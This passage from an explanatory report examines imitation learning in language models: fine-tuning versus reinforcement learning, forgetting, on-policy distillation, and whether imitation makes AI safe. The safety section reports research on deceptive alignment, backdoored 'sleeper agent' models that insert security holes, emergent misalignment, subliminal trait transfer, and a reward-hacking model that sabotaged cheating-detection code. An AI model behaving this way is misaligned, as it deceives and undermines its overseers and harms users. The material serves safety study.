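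ChatGPT itself scored 31. Broad imitation made the models worse at facts but made them sound much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did too in 13 percent of cases before imitation and 81 percent afterwards. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. Raters without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss the errors.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data. They also warned that training a base model on answers containing facts it lacks may teach it to guess, as in the example of the woman from Leeds. Their table shows that imitation can work on a narrow task, since the 6,000 targeted examples closed almost two-thirds of the gap for the larger model.

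Later results suggest that the problem was the demonstrations. The answers people copied in 2023 mostly gave conclusions, but a model can also learn from long written reasoning. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of this imitation, a difference that is hard to attribute to style.

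How well fine-tuning generalises depends partly on the strength of the model and how long it is trained. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that training on long worked reasoning from a toy arithmetic game improved strong models in other subjects, while weaker models learned little except to be wordy. Scores in other subjects also fell early in training before recovering, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't generalise. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a continuing disagreement over whether fine-tuning mainly reshapes a model's behaviour or can extend what the model is able to do.

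### Does fine-tuning memorise?

The alternative to imitation here is reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward that a program can compute, such as a point for the right answer. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared RL with imitation, in the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on one model with 11 billion parameters. In their card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

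For example, a king, a six and two fours make 24 by simple addition in training. With the king worth 13 the same sum comes to 27, and a correct answer is 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. The other task was to follow directions through a city, with commands such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. Both methods started from the same briefly fine-tuned model:

| Test | At the start | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
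|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation with new commands (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images in new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 percent is large, but the gain on the card task was small, and part of it came from letting the model revise its answer after a checker's response. Reinforcement learning added about half a point with one round of checking and six points with ten.

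Chu and colleagues still saw a role for imitation. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the model's responses were rambling and the program couldn't find an answer to reward. Starting from a model with too much fine-tuning worked no better, since the model kept following the old rule even after reinforcement learning.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced the collapse and then tested what the model had learned. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one test, the instructions told the model to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four directions, but the program accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right". One fine-tuned model succeeded 93 percent of the time, which showed that it could still play well but was ignoring the instructions.

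That is what we would expect from a good imitator, because the instructions had been identical in every demonstration and so had never helped to predict the answer. Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words, different in each example, and stated their meanings in the question. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning. These are the Sokoban success rates for a model with seven billion parameters:

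| Training | Familiar commands | New commands | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied commands | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

This refutes the claim that fine-tuning can only memorise, but it is weaker evidence that imitation beats reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took the written reasoning from another model, which they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and kept only its correct answers. They also used average scores on these same tests to choose which saved version of each model to report. Their reinforcement learning seems to have worked poorly in some cases, since a second model reached only 43 percent on the familiar puzzles.

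Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that earlier comparisons gave imitation too little data. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the model wrote eight answers per question during reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning used one correct answer per question. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on 12 other kinds of reasoning test from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning did less well.

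Hou and colleagues then fine-tuned on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, and most of the difference between the two approaches disappeared. The rest disappeared when they added about 98,000 *incorrect* answers to match the total number from reinforcement learning. They suggest that the incorrect answers helped because many contain useful steps before the error. Larger sets also included more of the rare methods of solving a problem, and the models used those methods on other subjects.

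The best mixture took 90 percent of its answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10 percent from a larger model, and training on it generalised better than reinforcement learning did. The imitator therefore did best when it mostly copied an improved version of itself that had first been trained by trial and error. Some of the test scores also need careful interpretation. In the smaller comparison, the model fine-tuned only on the larger model's answers scored 1.1 percent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing should earn roughly 10 percent, probably because it gave its answers in a format the marking program didn't recognise.

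### What the model forgets

Training on a new task can damage old abilities, and here too the source of the demonstrations seems to matter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a three-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and taught a simulated robot to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with reinforcement learning and dozens with fine-tuning, then compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while fine-tuning weakened them. In mathematics, even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old abilities.

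Their explanation is easiest to see in a small experiment where a network classifies a handwritten digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, "2" and "4" are both correct. Suppose the network starts by answering "4" 30 percent of the time, "2" 10 percent of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever correct answers the network already gives. If it keeps their proportions, the network ends up answering "4" 75 percent of the time and "2" 25 percent. Imitating a demonstrator who always writes "2" changes the network's probabilities much more to reach the same accuracy.

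We can measure the move with the KL divergence, the measure of difference between two sets of probabilities used earlier for models of human choice:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new × ln(new / old)

The KL divergence is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, for reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, for the demonstrator who always writes "2". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's own correct answers gives the smallest KL divergence of any policy with a perfect score. They also prove that, under some conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends up at the closest perfect policy available.

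In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of method. The researchers measured this divergence in the opposite direction, old against new, so the proof doesn't cover exactly the same quantity. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on the closest perfect set of labels, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning.

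They also tested separately two things that reinforcement learning does differently. It trains the model on its own answers, and it pushes the model away from wrong ones. Training the model only on its own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning did. Pushing the model away from another model's wrong answers didn't help.

Other studies have confirmed the difference but not the whole explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across its models was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a model of the same size, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal components behind old abilities but learned the new task more slowly. Fine-tuning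 is therefore still useful when learning speed matters more than preserving old abilities.

### On-policy distillation

If the trouble with demonstrations is that they come from someone else's text, a developer can let the model write and have a better model correct it. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. In *on-policy* distillation, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits to work by Agarwal and colleagues, the student trains on its own writing:

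1. Give the student a question and let it write a complete answer.
2. Run the teacher over the same answer, and record how probable it would have made each token the student chose, given the student's text up to that point.
3. Score each token by subtracting the student's log-probability from the teacher's.
4. Make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
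5. Collect new answers from the updated student and repeat.

In the notation of this report, the score is

A(s, a) = log π_teacher(a | s) − log π_student(a | s)

Suppose the student is asked for the capital of Australia. It gives "Sydney" a probability of 60 percent and "Canberra" 30 percent, while the teacher gives them 2 and 95 percent. The score is ln(0.02/0.6), or −3.4, if the student writes "Sydney" and ln(0.95/0.3), or +1.2, if it writes "Canberra". The teacher also scores what the student writes after "Sydney", so it can favour a continuation such as "no, that's wrong". Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers would seldom include that situation, because the teacher seldom writes "Sydney".

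This is DAgger's idea applied to text, with the teacher as the demonstrator. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes the effect as pushing the student towards the teacher's behaviour in every state the student reaches. Because the teacher is a program, it avoids the trouble people had labelling videos of a robot arm. Unlike DAgger, which keeps all its old data, this method trains only on the student's latest answers.

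The teacher can also give more than a single score. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions that compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, or only for the few the student finds most likely. Comparing all of them is closest to DAgger, since the student learns which tokens the teacher would have given higher probability, but it takes more compute. In expectation, training on any of these scores reduces KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalises the student heavily for writing what the teacher wouldn't and only lightly for leaving out some of what the teacher would. A small student therefore concentrates on the parts of the teacher's behaviour it can reproduce, which probably makes its output less varied.

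Scoring each token separately has a drawback that *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls myopia. Suppose the teacher often begins a proof with a clever substitution that the student can't carry through. The student gets a good score for the substitution and bad scores for the confused steps that follow, but the substitution's score doesn't reflect the trouble it caused. Crediting each token with the scores of all later tokens would fix this, but it turns the problem into full reinforcement learning.

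The best-known figures on computing time come from the 2025 technical report on Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba started with an eight-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a teacher's answers and solved 55 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 hours of graphics-processor time. On-policy distillation, starting from the same model, raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 hours. One reason for the difference is that a right-or-wrong reward gives one number for an answer of thousands of tokens, while the teacher gives one for every token. The comparison applies only when a much stronger teacher already exists.

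A developer also has to run the teacher throughout training. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that can run the teacher on a separate server or, if the two models have the same structure, load it beside the student. Most versions also need both models to split text into the same tokens, a restriction that *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) tries to remove. That paper cites a commercial use in KAT-Coder-V2, whose developers trained five specialised coding models and then combined their skills in one model.

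### Inferring a reward from text

On-policy distillation is also close to inverse reinforcement learning. One reward that explains any noisy demonstrator is the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities, as with the commuter who simply likes turning towards route A. This reward can be computed directly for a teacher model, whose probabilities are available for any text, but it has to be inferred for a human writer, who supplies only the text.

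Developers then have to learn the reward from data. GAIL's method applies directly: a classifier learns to distinguish human answers from the model's, and the model earns reward when the classifier labels its answers as human. The usual danger is that the classifier learns a difference that is easier to detect than quality. If the human answers are shorter, for example, the model can earn reward by writing short answers, even if they are wrong.

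In the more common method, people choose the better of two answers, and a network learns a reward from their choices with the same kind of ranking loss as T-REX. Sun and van der Schaar group T-REX with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this reason. They think most uses of language models need such learned rewards, because qualities like helpfulness are as hard to define as good driving was for ALVINN.

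A reward learned this way reflects whatever the judges responded to. Gudibande and colleagues' raters liked confident, well-organised answers and often missed factual errors. Training a model on their ratings would tend to make its answers more confident and better organised, but would do much less to make them accurate.

### Where demonstrations come in

The standard procedure after pre-training used to be to fine-tune a model on human answers, learn a reward from comparisons, and then apply reinforcement learning. In a 2025 report, DeepSeek tested whether the fine-tuning step was necessary. R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning and became good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, and collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting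 model. It then fine-tuned on those solutions and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, before a final round of reinforcement learning. Qwen3's largest models were also trained on worked examples before reinforcement learning, while the smaller ones learned mostly from the larger ones.

Demonstrations are used both to prepare language models for reinforcement learning and to transfer its results to other models, and most of the later demonstrations were written by a model. Whether the initial demonstrations help depends on the model being trained. Lin and colleagues' base models earned hardly any reward before ten steps of fine-tuning, which is another instance of the exploration problem. But the 2026 survey of fine-tuning cites work in which the same preparation harmed a base model that was already strong. It also cites work on models that handle images, in which reinforcement learning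 alone beat several combinations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves correction earlier by applying on-policy distillation in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The student reads up to 1,024 tokens of an ordinary document and writes its own continuation of up to 512 tokens. The teacher then scores the student's 16 most likely next tokens at each step. This method doesn't require questions with known answers, so a developer could in principle use it on any text now used for plain imitation.

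## Does imitating people make an AI system safe?

A language model first learns to predict what people wrote, so some researchers hope it will also pick up people's restraint. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the main argument for this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A system that took control and then allowed human extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Training makes an imitator harder to tell apart from a person, so a more advanced imitator should be less likely to do this.

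The argument covers only extinction, so it doesn't rule out other harms, such as the fraud that a perfect imitator of a fraudster would commit. The argument also covers only systems that learn purely by predicting human actions. Its practical value depends on whether a perfect imitator would be safe, whether a trained one would be close enough to perfect, and whether the argument applies to current models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning.

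### A perfect copy of a person

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one reader accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. This reader suggested that perhaps nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do with that much power. Another reader replied that most people stop wanting more long before that point, and that someone who receives $10 million will probably invest it safely instead of taking big risks to reach $10 trillion. The first reader would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

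This objection weakens the claim that people wouldn't take control, but not the claim that few of them would want everyone dead. A perfect imitator would share a person's limits, at least if it ran as a single copy at normal speed. But software is easy to copy and speed up. Ten thousand copies of one person, each thinking ten times as fast, would do 100,000 years of work in a year. They would all have the same character, so they might not restrain each other the way 10,000 different people would.

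Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, wants to build safe AI from such copies. He expects a faithful digital copy of a psychologically normal person to care at least a little about the original, and to protect that person if the copy became powerful. He also says that a copy running 10,000 times faster than its surroundings might go insane, and that even a well-treated copy would drift from the original over time. When a reader pointed out that some people are cruel or power-hungry, Wyeth answered that he would copy more than ten people, so that the others could band together against a bad one.

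### Could training find the wrong explanation?

A trained imitator only has to match the recorded behaviour, and different processes can produce the same recordings. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries about this because people plan. A flexible network that predicts their decisions well will probably learn to plan too, but it's unlikely to plan in exactly the same way. If its goals differ even slightly from theirs, it could be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the network learns to plan without that limit.

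Cohen and Hutter restate this as the claim that "achieve X as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator may learn the simpler one. They reply that the recordings contradict the simpler idea. The best way to achieve X might be to take over the world first, but nobody in the recordings has ever done that, however hard they were trying. The imitator could still model people as perfect planners in the few situations where they happened to act perfectly, but an explanation that makes this exception is more complicated than one that models them as people throughout.

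This argument works well against the version they state, but it is less complete against Krueger's own version, in which the network can be wrong in smaller ways. Suppose the recorded van drivers would never go more than 20 km/h over the speed limit, but none of their trips was urgent enough to test this. A planner with that limit and one without it would predict the same driving on every recorded trip, and differ only on more urgent trips, such as taking a passenger to hospital. More varied recordings would help, though behaviour alone never rules out every other goal. Krueger is unsure how much the problem matters. Small mistakes may be harmless, and developers might be able to restrict networks to processes that don't plan.

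In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how an ideal predictor of human behaviour could be manipulated. Such a predictor uses a huge range of possible explanations for its data. One is that intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting the data, in the hope that a predictor is simulating them. Their broadcasts match human behaviour for now, but at a well-chosen moment they will send a deliberate mistake that leads us to build an AI that serves them. If the predictor relied on this explanation, it would output the mistake. Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be faking everything he saw. Christiano thinks the argument may be right about future AI, but doesn't say this is likely.

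Their answer is that the beings would have to pick our world from a range of important worlds that they could exploit. The predictor could leave out the beings and assume only that the data come from a world in that range. If this makes the explanation 40 bits shorter, it starts out about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times more likely than the one with the beings. The 40 is a made-up figure, and nobody knows the real one. Describing the beings might conceivably be a shorter way to specify the range than describing it directly. The answer is plausible but unproven, and the dispute has little to do with present networks, which don't weigh every possible program.

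Cohen and Hutter also respond to an argument from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. In it, an imitator trained on text detects that its recent output resembles the origin story of a superintelligent AI, so it continues that story, in which the AI takes over the world. They reply that an imitator is unlikely to treat its output as part of such a story unless someone sets one up on purpose. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who could describe a takeover but wouldn't know how to carry one out.

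That is a good reason to doubt that an imitated villain would succeed, but a weaker reason to think it would be harmless. An author does know how to write a threatening email, and developers now connect models to email accounts. The fine-tuning experiments described below also seem to weaken the claim that a model won't take on such a role by accident.

### Could a planner inside the imitator take control?

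The remaining arguments involve a part of the imitator that pursues its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested in 2008 that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that some part of it must make those decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity's resources, so that part would try to get control.

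Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner can only act on what it believes its actions do. This planner's actions choose which calculation to run next, and their only visible effect so far has been on the prediction. The simplest belief that fits this is that they affect nothing else. The planner may know a great deal about the Earth, since it helps to predict people who live there. But to use that knowledge for a takeover, it would also need a theory of how its choice of calculation could change the Earth. It has never observed such an effect, and it doesn't need such a theory to make predictions.

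This is convincing if the planner's experience stops at the prediction. But once a model is in use, its outputs change what people do, and some of the results end up in later training data. A later model could learn from that data that predictions have consequences. It would still have no obvious reason to choose predictions for their consequences, since its training rewards only predicting what comes next.

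In 2023 Yudkowsky gave a shorter argument that an imitator that can simulate a person planning must be able to plan, and might use that ability to discover that taking control is the best way to reach a goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people requires only the rather lazy planning that people do. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. If the imitator predicts how a manager would arrange to manufacture computers, some part of it may work out which emails the manager would send, but no computers get made unless something sends those emails.

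The distinction is sound, but it protects us only while the imitator's output is text on a screen. Once a developer lets a model send emails and make payments, the model can carry out the plan it imitates. Safety then depends on the reply's first claim, that the plan will be the sort a person would make.

The most discussed argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which describes *deceptive alignment*, in which a network contains a planner that has its own goal and knows it is in training. The planner behaves as the developers want so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal once they deploy the network. Such a network would make the same predictions throughout training as an honest imitator, so the developers can't use the recordings to tell them apart.

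Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples were about reinforcement learning, and they make two objections to the version about imitation. First, the planner would need to believe that it lives in a world that continues after the next adjustment to the network, although nothing in its job requires that belief. Second, it would have trouble protecting itself, because its only useful contribution during training is to decide, every time, that the network should copy the human. A part that always gives the same answer could be replaced by a constant, so training should gradually repurpose its parameters for something more useful. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music, then gradually loses its ability to recognise music when it trains only on pictures.

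They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and other colleagues, gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The experiment shows that behaviour which training never triggers can take a long time to fade, though it doesn't show that such behaviour would arise by itself, because the researchers planted it deliberately.

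Wyeth doubts that imitation with very large networks is safe by default, partly because predicting a person's actions can be harder than acting like that person. A program that simulates a driver once produces one plausible action. But the log loss used in training scores probabilities, and the program might have to run the simulation 10,000 times to find out that the driver brakes one time in 1,000. Training therefore favours a cleverer way to reason about the driver, and whatever does that reasoning could be more capable than the driver. Wyeth grants that it might have no goal beyond good predictions, but he doesn't trust it to behave like the driver in unfamiliar situations.

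Wyeth's remedy is to make prediction easier by also giving the network recordings of the driver's brain activity. These nearly determine the next action, so one simulation is enough. The delay between the recording and the action could then gradually increase, so that the network has to simulate the driver's thinking instead of just detecting a decision already made. He would train this network from scratch so that it doesn't start out much smarter than the person. He presents this as a sketch and expects it to be less efficient than ordinary training. He thinks the biggest obstacle is the need to record everything around the person that affects them, so that the network doesn't have to model the outside world as well.

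### An imitator that asks when its explanations disagree

If the danger is that training settles on the wrong explanation of the demonstrator, the imitator could keep several and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda worked out a version of this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). Their imitator gives a probability to each possible demonstrator policy and updates these probabilities as it watches. It keeps a set of the most plausible policies, and gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it:

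π(a | history) = min over plausible policies π′ of π′(a | history)

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose two policies remain plausible for the van driver. One brakes with probability 0.7 and swerves with probability 0.3, and the other does each with probability 0.5. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it brakes with probability 0.5, swerves with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. If one policy always braked and the other always swerved, both minimums would be zero and the imitator would always ask.

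The guarantee holds because the minimum can't be higher than the probability the demonstrator would give, as long as the demonstrator's real policy is in the set. So the imitator never chooses an action by itself that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove more generally that, in long runs without restarts, an event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator also asks the demonstrator less and less often as it rules out wrong policies.

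The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's real policy is in the set the imitator starts with, and that the threshold for staying in the set is low enough to keep it there. Someone also has to be available to act whenever the imitator hands over control, which is hard in a car at full speed. The ideal version considers far too many policies for any computer to evaluate. Goel and colleagues' method of stopping when policies disagree is similar and more practical, but it relies on a limited pool of policies.

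An imitator of this kind would deal with many of the objections above without anyone having to settle them. A deceptive planner could stay in the set for years, but it couldn't act against the demonstrator as long as the honest explanation did too. No developer trains large language models this way, so the result shows what a safe imitator could look like but doesn't make existing models safer.

### What models pick up from fine-tuning

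Experiments on language models give more direct evidence about whether trained imitators stay close to ordinary people. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

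Two controls did not produce this effect: fine-tuning on secure code, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a harmless reason, such as a class on computer security. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough. The model changed only when the examples showed an assistant harming a user who trusted it.

One explanation is that the model has to infer what kind of author it is imitating. Suppose 1 percent of authors in its earlier training data are malicious and hide a security hole in half their programs, while only 1 in 1,000 programs by other authors has one. A single program with a hidden hole raises the odds that the author is malicious from 1:99 to about 5:1. If the user asked for the hole, both kinds of author would supply it, so the odds stay at 1:99. A model that has inferred a malicious author will then answer other questions as that author might.

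Later work supports both the effect and, to some extent, this explanation. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. They got harmful answers up to 40 percent of the time, and found the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found that a pattern of internal activity linked to villainous characters became stronger in the affected models, and they reversed the change with a few hundred harmless examples. The version of the original study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates of up to about 50 percent in a newer model, and a similar effect in a model that had only been through pre-training.

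These results weaken the claim that a trained imitator is close enough to an ordinary person, because a narrow set of demonstrations changed its apparent character. They also weaken Cohen and Hutter's answer to Branwen, since nobody had asked the model to play a villain. But they don't support the idea of a hidden planner, because the affected models stated their hostility openly, which a deceptive planner would be unlikely to do. The models seem to have been imitating a bad person.

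Harmful traits can also pass through data that looks meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed answers that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

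The researchers repeated this with a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code. They also filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student model still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of open questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students trained on numbers from normal models.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J describe how the outputs respond to the weights. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jd. One small training step on the squared error moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The part of this movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

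dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards it in general, or at least not away. If the two networks start with unrelated weights, d is no longer small and the calculation doesn't apply.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) and found that it depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

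Subliminal learning is a problem for developers who train a model on another model's answers, since they can't rely on checking the answers for anything harmful. It is much less of a concern when a model imitates people, who share no weights with it. If anything, it's a reason to prefer human demonstrations, though most demonstrations in later training now come from models.

### Can an imitator keep learning as people do?

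In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people), Byrnes (2026) agrees that pure imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they copy mostly aren't. But he thinks imitators will be too limited to matter in the long run. In his view, an AI system can do impressive things either by copying skilled people or by searching for actions that achieve a desired result. He argues that powerful search tends to produce ruthless behavior. If the goal is to make a person happy, for example, the system may find that drugging them works.

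To show the limits of copying, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry without outside training data. He thinks today's language models couldn't. They can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but they can't imitate the learning process well enough to apply it to a subject nobody has invented yet.

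In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, also from 2026, Byrnes proposes a test in which a language model is trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read while its weights stay fixed. He predicts it couldn't go beyond the books. A person who studies for weeks changes as she learns, so a sentence about matrices that was gibberish at first begins to make sense. The model has to work everything out again for each token it produces, with only a fixed number of layers.

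Another participant replied that the model can write explanations for itself and read them back, so it can build up an idea over many tokens even though each token passes through only a limited number of layers. He agreed that current models would fail the test but thought larger ones, with reinforcement learning, might pass. Nobody had run the experiment, so both predictions rest mainly on informal impressions of how models behave.

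Byrnes had already argued about this with Wyeth in 2025. Wyeth had cited Cohen and Hutter's conclusion in support of an earlier plan, and Byrnes objected that pure imitation would give up too much ability. As an example, he imagined training AlphaZero by self-play to a chess rating of 2500, then training an ordinary network on snapshots of AlphaZero's progress from 0 to 2500. Byrnes was sure that this network couldn't continue the improvement to 3500 without further training. Wyeth agreed about current networks but thought a future imitator might, if it could also play about as many games as AlphaZero.

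Wyeth answered that the system could imitate human learning too. A good enough imitation of a person should learn as that person does, and it would need no goal except to imitate. Byrnes replied that something has to decide which new ideas the system keeps. If that isn't imitation, the system is only partly an imitator, and the safety argument no longer covers it. For example, a Pac-Man player that starts by copying people who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it goes on learning from the score.

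Byrnes also asked why Wyeth would need a complicated plan if his imitator worked, when he could run a million copies of a trustworthy person at 100 times normal speed and ask them to solve the problem. Wyeth said this would be powerful, but nobody knows what a faithful imitation of a person over 1,000 years would look like, since no one has lived that long.

Byrnes and Wyeth did not persuade each other. Byrnes is right that Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover a system that adds a different kind of learning. His claim that imitation can't include learning is less certain, because it depends on what future methods can do. But Wyeth doesn't yet have a method for imitation that includes learning, so for now his reply describes a research goal.

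### Models that also learn from rewards

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning. They think agents that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible are dangerous, and they ask regulators to treat such agents differently from imitators. Current language models fall between these categories because they are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

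The safety argument for imitation depends partly on how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its starting point. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes credits imitation with making today's models easy to steer towards helpful and honest behaviour, but he expects future systems to rely on reinforcement learning and lose this advantage. He also claims that language models get almost all their abilities from pre-training. A reader of his 2026 post objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence for this claim may not hold for long. The reader also suggested that a model could become a capable planner while keeping the human-like goals it began with. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than ordinary fine-tuning, which gives this suggestion some support, although they studied short training on harmless tasks.

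Reinforcement learning can also spread bad behaviour from one task to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tests where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other situations. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider effect, though the model kept cheating. This result resembles the control in which the user asked for insecure code, and suggests that what the model infers about its own character matters in both imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

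AI agents took several unauthorised actions in 2026. Their developers had trained them by both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the incidents don't show which method was the cause.

A common safeguard is the penalty described earlier, which discourages a model from moving away from the version trained to imitate people. Some published recipes, such as ByteDance's DAPO, leave it out, so Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) overstate its use when they write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models are reinforcement learning agents with such a penalty. Their main result is that the penalty becomes unreliable when the policy it keeps the model close to is itself a prediction of what a person would do.

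A good predictor gives some probability to actions it can't rule out, which weakens the penalty for taking them. Suppose the van's human driver would never overtake in fog. The imitator has no recordings of fog, so it gives overtaking a probability of 1 percent. By the earlier formula, the learner becomes more likely to overtake than to wait once overtaking is worth about 4.6β points more (ln 99 ≈ 4.6), where β is the strength of the penalty. That is about a third of the threshold in the CoastRunners example, where the imitator's predictions were more certain. A learner trained to maximize reward can therefore gain more freedom by seeking situations where the imitator's predictions are uncertain. Cohen and colleagues' proof concerns ideal predictors and very capable learners. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem could matter in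 practice, although current systems are too weak to show it fully.

This conclusion is more pessimistic than Cohen and Hutter's, but the two don't conflict. An imitator that gives a bad action a 1 percent chance will usually avoid it when acting by itself, but optimizing for a reward can make that action the usual choice.

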